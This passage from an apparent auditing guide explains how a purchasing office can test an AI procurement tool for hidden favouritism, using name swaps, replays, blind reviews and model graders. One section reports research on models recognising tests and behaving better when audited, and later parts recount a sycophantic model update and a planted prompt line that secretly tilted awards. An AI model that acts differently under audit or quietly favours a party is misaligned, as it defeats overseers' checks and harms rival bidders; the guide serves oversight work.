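Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, offer a good model for replacing names. They gave four language models 24 shopping questions in Italian, each with five product pages to rank. On one page they replaced every name with a placeholder, including product names, codes and the web address. They then filled the placeholders with the original names, another real brand's names or invented ones. They chose a page that had ranked near the middle in a trial run, so it could move up or down, and rotated the order so that every page appeared equally often in every position.

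The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a gain of 0.44 places. Three rewrites that kept the facts the same moved it by only about 0.02 places. But a less popular real brand also beat the invented one, by 0.19 places, and the researchers found no significant difference between the more and less popular real brands. Part of the advantage therefore came from having a name the model recognised. If the purchasing office replaced V's name with an invented one but kept its rivals' real names, it could mistake this general advantage for a bias toward V.

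The office should therefore change everyone's name together.

| Replacement for all five bidders | What a change in V's wins suggests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Codes such as "Bidder A" | V's name helps it more than rivals' names help them | The file no longer looks like a real purchase |
| Invented names | The same | A web search finds no such companies |
| One another's real names | The tool prefers V's name to the names of those rivals | The text of a bid may not fit its new name |

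Exchanging the bidders' names gives the most direct evidence of favouritism. In purchase 212, V Seating scored 86 and W scored 85. If W's bid wins when it carries V Seating's name, the name decided the purchase. The exchange moves any bonus for V Seating's name from V's bid to W's, so it changes the gap between them by twice as much as hiding the names would.

The monitor can also rotate the names through five versions, so that each name appears once on each bid. A tool that ignored names would choose the same bid every time, so each name would win exactly once. Over 100 purchases, V's name should win 100 of the 500 replays however good V's own bids are, so the quality of those bids can't explain a result of 150 wins.

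The tool could give a lower rating to a bid that describes one company's products under another's name. Monaco and colleagues estimated that this kind of mismatch lowered a page's ranking by 0.08 places, which wasn't statistically significant. The effect may be larger for public bids, because they contain more detail about the bidder.

### Identities that show through the text

Removing names doesn't always hide a company. When Monaco and colleagues asked the models which brand a nameless page belonged to, the models were right 38% of the time. The rate ranged from zero for four pages to 100% for two pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary. Because the models were invited to guess the brand, which they weren't in the ranking task, 38% is probably an upper limit on how often they recognised it while ranking. The overall effect of the brand name was not smaller for pages that the models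 recognised more easily.

The purchasing office can run the same check by giving the tool a bid with the name removed and asking which bidder wrote it. With five known bidders, a random guess would be right 20% of the time. If the tool identifies V's bids much more often than that, the monitor should look for the clues, such as a patented mechanism, a slogan or a reference to a past contract, and replace them with neutral wording that keeps the facts. A second person should confirm that no price or specification changed.

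If the tool can still recognise a party without its name, the test can understate the tilt. Suppose the tool recognises V in 38% of the nameless bids and favours it there as before. The measured tilt then falls from 3 points to 1.9, and the number of pairs needed to detect it rises from 350 to about 560. Finding no tilt is therefore weak evidence that the tool is fair if it can still identify the bidders.

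### When reputation is a proper reason

An agency may be allowed to consider a company's past performance. Hiding V's name could then remove a legitimate advantage, and the monitor would wrongly count that advantage as a tilt. The monitor can avoid this by removing only the name and keeping the record, so that the file reads "Bidder A delivered 96% of orders on time". When the monitor exchanges names, the delivery record, the insurance certificate and any legal preference for small firms stay with the original bid.

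If V still does better under its own name, the tool is relying on something outside the file. That could be accurate knowledge, such as that V's chairs last longer. If the published criteria include durability, the office can add durability evidence for all five bidders and replay the purchases. If V's advantage then disappears, missing information was the likely cause. If the criteria don't include durability, the advantage counts as a tilt.

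### Keeping replays apart from real purchases

A replay contains false information by design, and that information must not reach the live system. If the tool saved a note that V had offered W's low price, the note could influence next month's recommendations. A tool that learns from past decisions could learn from hundreds of invented results. The monitor needs a separate account that can't issue orders, contact bidders or save anything to the tool's memory. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the memory in the original log entry, and its results should go in a separate log.

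The replay should also reuse the documents the tool retrieved the first time, with the names changed in them too, because a live search for an exchanged name would return the wrong company's records. But this replay would miss any favouritism in the search itself. Monaco and colleagues found that, on travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search already named 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned, compared with 7% of the least popular. The monitor can check for this by counting the logged searches for V and for each rival.

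If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can see the replays. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them, training on them or treating them differently from other requests.

### Policy options and political parties

Swapping names also works for policy advice, but the answers are paragraphs, so someone has to grade them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refuses either request. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95%.

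Anthropic was testing its own products and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, but it checked the grades with other models. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. High agreement can still hide a problem with one model's results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt asked. An agency should have people read a sample of the pairs, particularly those on which the graders disagree.

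Later work has extended the design. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs named people, such as Obama and Reagan, as well as ideas, and scores tone separately from helpfulness. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs to test whether labels used in training could make a model more even-handed. Anthropic still tests its new models for bias and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

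Opposing policies differ in substance, so one may deserve more caveats than the other. A test for bias toward a political party therefore has to use the same proposal each time and change only its sponsor.

### The same cases on an earlier version

A monitor can also keep the names and run the same purchases through the old and new versions of the model. This separates the effect of an update from the effects of changes in prices, bidders and officials. The same paired test applies, with "old version" and "new version" in place of "names hidden" and "names shown".

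It helps to run both versions with and without names. If the new version recommends V in 23% of purchases with names and 20% without, while the old one recommends it in 20% either way, the update has introduced a preference for V's name. If V rises to 23% in both cases, the new version probably weighs warranties or delivery times differently, which may or may not suit the office's criteria.

Agencies should repeat the name swap after every update, even when the supplier truthfully says that the update had nothing to do with companies or purchasing. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) examined three sets of openly available models at successive stages of training. During the stage in which models learn which of two answers is better, the probability of choosing certain brands rose by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training data contained almost no brand comparisons.

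This works only if the old version is still available. If the supplier is about to retire it, the monitor should first run a fixed set of several hundred purchases through it and save the results.

### The same cases on another developer's model

Comparing the purchasing tool with another developer's model can miss favouritism, because models often share preferences. If both favour V's name, the comparison will show no difference. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. Their most common answer was Nike when they were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, and models from every major developer changed in similar ways.

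Comparing different models' recommendations is more useful when a tool may favour its own developer. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models recommended it in 15%. For an ordinary supplier, the office should run the name swap on each model and compare the results, because a difference in how often two models recommend V may mean only that one gives more weight to price.

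### Noticing a change nobody announced

Żatuchin notes that a provider can change how it compresses a hosted model, routes requests or filters answers without issuing a new version. The office would see the same version number in every log entry and have no reason to run its update tests.

To catch drift, the monitor can replay a fixed set of old purchases every week. The set should include every party on the watch list and consist mostly of near-ties, because slight drift won't change the outcome of a purchase with a clear winner. Checking for identical wording doesn't work, because the tool's output can vary between runs without any drift. Żatuchin reanalysed tests run at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and found that results still varied between runs for every model and task.

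The monitor has to compare how often each bid wins. Suppose V wins one of these purchases in 6 of 20 runs before a certain date and in 15 of 20 after it. A permutation test shuffles the 40 results many times and counts how often a gap at least that large appears by chance, which here would be about once in 100 shuffles. If the set contains 50 purchases, chance could produce one such result every few weeks, so the monitor should apply the usual correction for multiple comparisons or test the whole set together.

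Some common drift tests perform poorly on small samples. Żatuchin tried three of them on 180 sets of answers to politically neutral questions, where little drift was expected. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, flagged none. The Population Stability Index, a common industry measure, flagged one but was unreliable elsewhere with only five runs on each side. A regression test flagged 142, and Żatuchin now recommends replacing it with a permutation test. The monitor should also set a minimum size for a change worth investigating, because even a trivial change becomes statistically significant with enough runs.

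When the weekly results change, the monitor should ask the supplier what happened and repeat the name swap straight away, because a new filter and a new preference for V could look the same at first.

### Whether the tool can recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's work on that model, in which researchers suppressed its internal signs that it was being tested. Misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly, while most other results changed little. A later thezvi post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that the newer model mentioned being tested more often than other recent models, though one measure suggested the opposite. These findings come from tasks quite unlike choosing between two chairs, but a tool built to favour V secretly would be harder to detect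 if it stopped doing so during an audit.

Replays of real purchases are much harder to detect as tests than artificial questions about which of two companies is better, because they contain the same forms, documents and untidy bids as everyday work. Some clues remain, such as an old date, an unknown bidder, a disabled search function or the same purchase arriving ten times in an hour. The monitor can reduce these by keeping the original date in the file, swapping real bidders' names, and spreading the runs through working hours among ordinary requests.

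In live use the tool recommended V in 45 of the month's 150 near-ties, so replaying those purchases unchanged should give a similar number. If the replays give 31, the tilt towards V has largely disappeared under test. The tool may have recognised the replays, the supplier may have changed the model, or the monitor may have failed to restore the memory properly. The monitor should rule out a changed model and a badly restored memory before concluding that the tool recognised the replays. Meanwhile, the monitor shouldn't accept a name swap that shows no favouritism as evidence that the tool is fair.

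Replays also can't expose a preference triggered by something they leave unchanged. If the tool favours a harmless-looking phrase that V puts in every bid, V will still win when its name is changed. A monitor who suspects this can have someone rewrite the bids in plain language, then replay them.

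## Reviewing a sample of recommendations

A statistical test can show that Supplier V wins too many near-ties, and a name swap can show that its name is the cause. Reviewers have to read the cases to learn how the tool turns the name into a ranking, or whether V has a real advantage that the office forgot to log. Reading also works when there are too few decisions for a statistical test, since a ministry with nine near-ties a year can review all nine.

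V's files look fine one at a time because the reasons in them are true, so a reviewer should compare similar files. She could take 20 near-ties between V and a rival in which V offered the longer warranty, and 20 in which the rival did. Suppose the tool gave the warranty as its deciding reason in 14 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the tool weighed warranties evenly, a gap that wide would turn up by chance about once in a hundred such samples. If V's warranties cover labour and its rivals' cover only parts, the tool may be right to give V's more weight, and the office should add labour cover to its baseline. If the warranties differ only in length, she has probably found how the tool favours V.

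### Which cases to read

In a simple random sample, every purchase has the same chance of selection, so the results apply to the whole month, within sampling error. But it is an inefficient way to look for a tilt toward favoured parties, because a tilt is unlikely to show in the roughly 70% of files that will have a clear winner.

A risk-based sample concentrates on cases that look suspicious, such as large contracts that V won narrowly, requirements that only one bidder could meet, or near-ties that an official signed within seconds. This is the quickest way to find a bad case, but it can't show how common bad cases are.

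Complaints and appeals have the same weakness. IDR, an Indian magazine on development, describes a 2016 pilot in Hyderabad in which the state of Telangana matched data across government databases and cancelled about 100,000 ration cards. About 19,000 people reapplied, and officials restored some 14,000 cards, or roughly three in four. A court later ordered a re-check of cancelled cards and rejected applications, and by July 2022 officials had approved 15,471 of 205,734 applications, or 7.5%. Neither figure gives the error rate for all the cancelled cards, since people may not reapply for many reasons other than being ineligible. Re-checking a few hundred cancelled cards drawn at random would have given a usable estimate.

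To draw a stratified sample, the monitor divides the purchases into groups and picks a set number from each. She can take more of the near-ties and large contracts, as long as she corrects for it afterwards. To do this, she weights each case by the number of purchases in its group divided by the number sampled from that group.

The table covers 1,000 purchases over two months at the invented office. As in the earlier example of weighting by value, one near-tie in ten is worth $530,000 and the others are worth $30,000 each. Reviewers blindly re-decided 190 purchases.

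| Group | Purchases | Sampled | Weight | Tool chose V | Reviewer chose V | Weighted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large near-ties | 30 | 30 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Other near-ties | 270 | 90 | 3 | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Clear winner | 700 | 70 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | | 50 | 38 | 30 |

With weights, V's excess is 30 cases in 1,000, or 3 points. Without them it would be 12 in 190, or 6.3 points, about double the true figure. Using the same weights, the money involved is 3 × $530,000 + 27 × $30,000 = $2.4 million, two-thirds of it in three contracts.

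Weighting magnifies errors, so one careless re-decision among the clear winners counts as ten purchases and moves the estimate by a full point. With a sample this small, the 95% range for the excess runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the office couldn't conclude that there was a tilt. The monitor should also report any risk-based cases separately, because nobody knows their chance of selection, so they can't be weighted properly.

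### Why the reviewer shouldn't see the recommendation

In an ordinary file review, the reviewer sees the recommendation and judges whether it is acceptable, while in a blind re-decision she picks the winner herself without seeing the recommendation, preferably from bids with the names replaced. Experiments on people given biased AI advice suggest that this difference matters.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Each task offered two white and two non-white men with equally good résumés, plus one unqualified applicant. Participants had four minutes to choose three, which forced them to favour one group or the other. Across 1,526 of these tasks, participants did not significantly favour either group when they had no AI or an even-handed one.

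Participants who saw recommendations from a biased AI followed its bias closely. When the AI favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. When it recommended only white applicants, participants favoured them 90% of the time. Reversing the AI's preference shifted participants' choices about as far the other way. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, and even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were swayed by them in some conditions.

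Equally qualified applicants are much like near-ties, so the result is relevant to purchasing. But most participants were not professional recruiters, and even the moderate bias was larger than V's 10 points.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed.

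One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. So staff who often disagree with a tool can still pass on its bias. In the Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone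 is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Advice can also change how much evidence people ask for. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) found that those who got recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgement than those who used the AI to test hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but they made different kinds of errors, so an accuracy check would have missed the effect. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

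Forming an opinion first only partly protects a reviewer from being swayed by the tool. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not that improved their answer. The purchasing office should therefore record the reviewer's choice before she sees the tool's, and use that first choice in the count even if she later changes her mind.

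### What blind re-decision costs

Suppose only one of the tool and the reviewer picks V in 15% of purchases: the tool alone in 9% and the reviewer alone in 6%. The difference is the 3-point tilt. The formula for paired name swaps gives the number of re-decisions needed to detect it:

n = (1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.386)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

Reviewing 1,300 cases at half an hour each would take 650 hours, or about four months' work for one person. The name swap needed only about 350 purchases to detect the same tilt, because a tool usually gives the same recommendation when only the name changes, while two competent judges often differ. If reviewers could see the tool's recommendation and disagreed with it half as often as a result, the measured tilt would shrink to 1.5 points and the office would need about 2,600 cases to detect it.

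Reviewing only near-ties helps. If the reviewer and the tool agree on these cases no more often than they would by chance, the tool alone picks V in 24% of them (30% × 80%) and the reviewer alone in 14% (70% × 20%). Detecting that 10-point difference takes about 300 near-ties, or 150 hours of review. The test of the record can detect it with 137 near-ties and requires no reading.

Blind re-decision is therefore a poor way to search for a small tilt. It is better for checking the assumptions behind the cheaper tests. Reviewers can score qualities such as comfort for use in the choice model, and they can show whether competent people disagree about the purchases that the monitor classes as near-ties. They can also judge whether a preference found by other means is justified, and examine a single $5 million contract, which no statistical test could assess in isolation.

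The comparison can't reveal a preference that the reviewers share with the tool. If the purchasing staff have liked V for years, they may choose it in 30% of near-ties on their own, as often as the tool does, and the comparison will show no tilt. Hiding the names and borrowing reviewers from another office reduces this risk. A second blind reviewer on some of the cases is also worth the expense, because it shows how much of the disagreement with the tool is ordinary difference of opinion.

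### Reading the overrides

Officials' overrides can favour a supplier even when the tool is fair. Suppose that in one month the tool recommends supplier V for 100 purchases and its rivals for 400. Officials override 4 of the recommendations for V and 40 of those for its rivals, and a quarter of those 40 contracts go to V. V ends up with 96 + 10 = 106 contracts, but a count of the tool's recommendations would show only the 100 it deserved.

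The monitor should therefore count, for each party, the overrides that take a contract away from it and those that give it one. These counts are only a first check, because a party whose bids the tool often misjudges will rightly have more overrides. Blind re-decisions allow a better comparison. A year of them might produce 40 near-ties in which the reviewer chose V and the tool didn't, and 40 in which the reviewer chose W and the tool didn't. If officials had overridden the tool in V's favour in 12 of the first 40, but in W's favour in only 3 of the second 40, W would be losing contracts because officials corrected fewer of the recommendations against it. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

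Gaudeul and colleagues found reason to expect such patterns. German and Italian professionals said they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and these preferences affected their choices. The researchers conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit themselves. In their analysis, however, personal preferences had the same influence with an AI as without one, so the AI may have left an existing habit in place.

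Overrides can also hide a tool's bias toward one party. Suppose officials know that V delivers late and reverse 15 of the tool's recommendations for V each month. V's awards will look normal until those officials leave. A high rate of overrides against one party is a reason to ask the staff what they know.

Very few overrides of any kind may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it. IDR suggests asking whether the official could understand the recommendation, had other relevant information, and had the authority and time to disagree. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A short written rule would also give the monitor a standard for checking each override.

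### Automated graders

A language model can read every recommendation in the log for far less than human reviewers would cost. Companies already use models to grade answers for political bias, and their experience shows what such graders can miss.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political perspectives. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of live ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias.

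That figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of all ChatGPT responses, most of which are not about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. Similarly, V's 15 extra recommendations a month would be only 0.01% of the purchasing tool's answers if it produced 150,000 answers of all kinds each month.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample or the grader's error rate. Even if the grader had found no bias, the sample would have needed about 30,000 responses to support a figure that low. The evaluation also left out behaviour tied to web search, and OpenAI used its own model to grade its own product.

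Outside testing has produced different results. In a Washington Post test of OpenAI's later GPT-5.5, 80% of the answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) reports that the Post asked a little over two dozen questions, required 30-word answers and had journalists grade them. Such short answers leave little room for two sides, and ordinary users rarely ask for answers that short, so both results could be accurate.

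Models can also respond differently depending on how they are accessed. The research studio Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces to tell models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same request. OpenAI objected that the developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. If so, an agency that builds its own tool through that interface can't rely on OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT.

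OpenAI has continued to sample traffic. Its system card for GPT-5.5, its published report on the model's safety, uses real conversations with identifying details removed to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit with a better design for finding small differences. Just before the midterm elections, 160 users put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

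With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. No reader would notice a shift that small in one answer. The researchers detected it by comparing matched answers and using the repeated questions to measure ordinary variation. The results are preliminary, and in a repeat after the election the shift was no longer statistically significant.

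The purchasing office could also remove the bidders' names, have a grader record the deciding reason in each near-tie, and then compare the reasons across suppliers. Asking the grader whether a single recommendation is biased would be useless, because each of V's recommendations is sound on its own.

Before relying on a grader, the office should have two people label the same answers independently, settle their disagreements, and compare the agreed labels with the grader's. It should calculate the grader's error rates separately for each party, as shown in this invented check of whether recommendations are well reasoned.

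| | Recommendations of V | Recommendations of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by people | 100 | 100 |
| Badly reasoned, according to the people | 20 | 20 |
| Badly reasoned ones the grader caught | 8 | 16 |
| Sound ones the grader flagged by mistake | 4 | 4 |
| Total flagged by the grader | 12 | 20 |

The grader agrees with the people in 176 of 200 cases, or 88%, which sounds respectable. But it misses 12 of V's 20 bad recommendations, and its totals make V's recommendations look better reasoned than its rivals' when they are equally good. A standard correction recovers the true rate:

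true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad ones caught − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 20% for V and (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 20% for its rivals. The correction is rough because, with only 20 bad recommendations per party, the grader's true catch rate for V could be from about 19% to 64%. The office would need several times as many labels before using the corrected figures in a formal finding.

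A grader built on the same model as the tool is the most likely to make this kind of error. If the model has learned to favour V, it may treat V's warranty as a convincing reason both when it ranks the bids and when it grades the ranking. Using a grader from another developer helps, but models from different developers often share preferences, so human labels are still necessary.

A second model also needs calibrating. When Anthropic compared its Claude grader with GPT-5, it couldn't match their confidence thresholds exactly because the two models produced their scores differently.

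### A calendar for the purchasing office

IDR recommends periodic assessment by people who neither built nor operate the tool, with depth and frequency matched to the harm an error could do. No study has established the best intervals, so the following is a judgement about what one office could manage. It assumes four updates a year, 30 minutes for each blind re-decision and 15 minutes to read or label each file.

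| When | Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Blind re-decision of 25 near-ties drawn at random | 150 |
| Every quarter | Compare the reasons in 40 near-ties side by side, and count overrides by party | 40 |
| Two weeks after each update | Compare the reasons in 40 near-ties from before the update with 40 from after it, and rerun the grader on its labelled answers | 80 |
| Every year | Two people label 200 new answers for the grader, and the monitor tests the year's 300 re-decisions together | 100 |

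The total is 370 hours, a little over half the time needed for the 1,300 re-decisions. Reviewers also check cases that look suspicious and every near-tie above a value the agency sets in advance, which adds to the total.

A change in the tool's sources should count as an update even if the supplier announces nothing. When the Princeton researchers repeated their audit about a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to questions about voting, up from 2 of 576, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the election, answers to 78% of such questions cited Democracy Works, a provider of official voting information, and afterwards none did. The end of the election may explain both changes. If a source that a purchasing tool often cited disappeared from its answers within two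 weeks, that would justify an immediate extra review.

The monitor should draw each month's cases only after the month ends. If officials knew in advance which near-ties a reviewer would decide again, they could take more care over those 25 and sign the other 125 as usual.

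## What to do when a tilt is found

On 1 September the supplier of the purchasing tool installs an update with a new model version, a new system prompt and refreshed delivery records. Until then, Supplier V had won its fair share of near-ties, 20%. On Monday 28 September the near-tie chart passes its threshold of 5. V has won 44 of the 140 near-ties since the update, when its fair share would be 28.

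The agency has to check whether the tilt is real, limit the damage, find the cause and remedy any harm to the favoured party's rivals.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the log, the memory and both versions of the tool | AI officer | 28 September |
| Confirm the tilt on fresh cases and rule out legitimate causes | AI officer | 30 September |
| Take near-ties away from the tool | Head of the agency | 1 October |
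| Locate the cause | AI officer and inspector general | 14 October |
| Notify the bidders and other offices that use the tool | Head of the agency | 28 October |
| Decide what to do about past awards | Head of the agency, with lawyers | 30 November |
| Verify the repair and restart the chart | AI officer, then inspector general | Before the tool ranks near-ties again |

No rule sets these deadlines, and a smaller body might need longer. The inspector general learns of the alarm on the first day, and the tool's supplier learns the details once the evidence is secured.

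The agency should decide in advance which result triggers each step. Otherwise the officials who chose the tool may dismiss a 10-point tilt as too small to matter. In this example, an inquiry starts when the chart passes 5. The agency stops using the tool for near-ties if V does significantly better, by at least 5 points, with its name shown than with it hidden. If nobody has found the cause after 30 days, the agency stops using the tool altogether.

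It makes sense to require less evidence to start an inquiry than to restrict the tool. A fair tool sets off V's chart about once in three years, and that false alarm takes two days of replays to investigate. A real tilt sends about $1.2 million of orders to the wrong company each month. But if every alarm shut the tool down, staff would soon press for a higher threshold.

### Preserving the evidence

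The AI officer stops all deletion, copies the log, the stored memory and the retrieved documents, and asks the tool's supplier to keep the old and new versions of the model and prompt. The contract should give the agency access to the logs and prompts, require the supplier to keep each previous version available for at least 90 days, and allow the agency to return to a previous version within one working day or suspend the tool without penalty.

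The request to the supplier shouldn't mention V, because naming it could warn whoever planted the tilt to delete the evidence. If the agency sends the same request after every alarm, and occasionally as a drill, the supplier can learn little from receiving one. Until the replays confirm the tilt, only the AI officer, the inspector general, the head of the agency and a lawyer need to know which party is involved. Limiting who knows also protects V, which may have done nothing wrong.

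Secrecy needs an end date, or the agency could use it to bury the finding. After 30 days, the inspector general should either publish the result or explain the delay in writing to the national audit office.

### Confirming the tilt and ruling out legitimate causes

The 140 near-ties that set off the alarm can't confirm it, because the chart stops when V's score is high, so those cases tend to exaggerate the tilt. August's 150 near-ties did not contribute to the alarm, so the AI officer runs them through the updated tool, five times with the bidders' names and five times without. V wins an average of 45 per run with names and 30 without.

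Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) similarly separated the search from the test in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, which examined software that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had used to choose students for fraud checks. Their method grouped students without using data on their origins, then looked for the group with the most high-risk labels. Some group will always have the most, so they searched in one part of the data and tested the result on another. In trials with no real difference between groups, this split and the Bonferroni correction together prevented false findings.

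V's rise could also have a legitimate cause. If V had cut its prices by 1%, the choice model would give it about 35 of 150 five-way near-ties. If one rival had stopped bidding, V's fair number would be 37 or 38, which would explain half the excess. A better product should raise V's share mainly in the category where V sells it.

None of these can explain the August replays, because the replayed bids predate any change in September. The office should still recalculate the September baseline, since a price cut and a tilt can happen in the same month. If the name swap had shown no difference, the tool might have been favouring something in V's bids other than its name. The monitor would then have to wait about a month for enough new near-ties to test the record again.

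### Limiting use while the inquiry continues

Once the replays have confirmed the tilt, the agency shouldn't wait for an explanation before acting. The quickest remedy is to go back to the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such rollback. An update had made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

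An agency would do well to match that speed, but the case is an incomplete model for government. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users in a small trial liked the update. Users could notice flattery in a single conversation, but they could not notice a tilt toward V that way. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, while an agency's control depends on its contract. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to contact people who had already acted on bad advice.

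If the old version is unavailable or also suspect, officials can decide the near-ties themselves from files with the names removed. At half an hour per near-tie, this takes 75 hours a month. Switching the tool off completely would mean ranking all 500 purchases by hand, which would take 250 hours, so the agency should know beforehand who would do it.

Where the law allows, the office could instead draw lots among the tied bids. DUO has similarly chosen students for checks at random since June 2023, when it stopped scoring them. The Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) regards this as temporary, because random checks find less fraud and disturb more honest students than a sound risk profile would. Drawing lots has much smaller drawbacks for a purchasing office, because it applies only to near-ties.

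### Locating the cause

The update changed several things at once, and the cases and officials' requests also differed between August and September. To separate these effects, the AI officer changes one component at a time. In the middle column of the table, only the named component comes from September and everything else comes from August, while the right column is the reverse. Each figure is V's average number of wins in 150 near-ties over five runs, so the exercise takes 10,500 runs.

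| Component changed | August, with September's component | September, with August's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 |
| Model version | 31 | 44 |
| Instructions | 44 | 30 |
| Retrieved documents | 30 | 46 |
| Stored memory | 30 | 45 |
| Case mix | 29 | 45 |
| Wording of officials' requests | 31 | 44 |

Differences of one or two wins are within the tool's random variation. The new instructions alone produce nearly all of the tilt, and restoring the old ones removes it.

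The right column shows causes that work only in combination. In an early assessment of its own update, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the sycophancy. If a new model and a new prompt favoured V only when used together, adding either one to the August version would leave V at about 30. Removing either one from the September version would bring V down to about 30, so both rows would stand out in the right column.

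Officials' overrides can't have caused this alarm, because the chart counts what the tool recommended. But the inspector general should also check the overrides and any runs that officials discarded, since officials may have used them to add to V's advantage.

The new system prompt adds nine lines. The AI officer removes them one at a time, and V's wins fall back to 30 only when one particular line is missing. That line is an instruction to prefer, when bids are close, a supplier whose catalogue connects to the ordering system. V is the only one of the five suppliers with such a catalogue. The office never adopted this preference as a criterion, and it never appeared in the reasons the tool gave for choosing V.

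xAI searched for a fault in much the same way in July 2025, after its Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages. An update to code that fed into Grok had brought back old instructions, and it was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, says the company tested the instructions by removing parts of them and identified three lines as responsible. One of the three told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison then found that this line was missing from the history of prompts xAI had published. An agency should therefore rely on the prompt text in its own log and not on a published version.

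### Why a located cause doesn't prove intent

The line about catalogues explains V's extra wins, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to help V. An engineer may have added it to save clerks from typing in orders by hand. Someone V had bribed could also have added the same line, and the replays would have given the same results.

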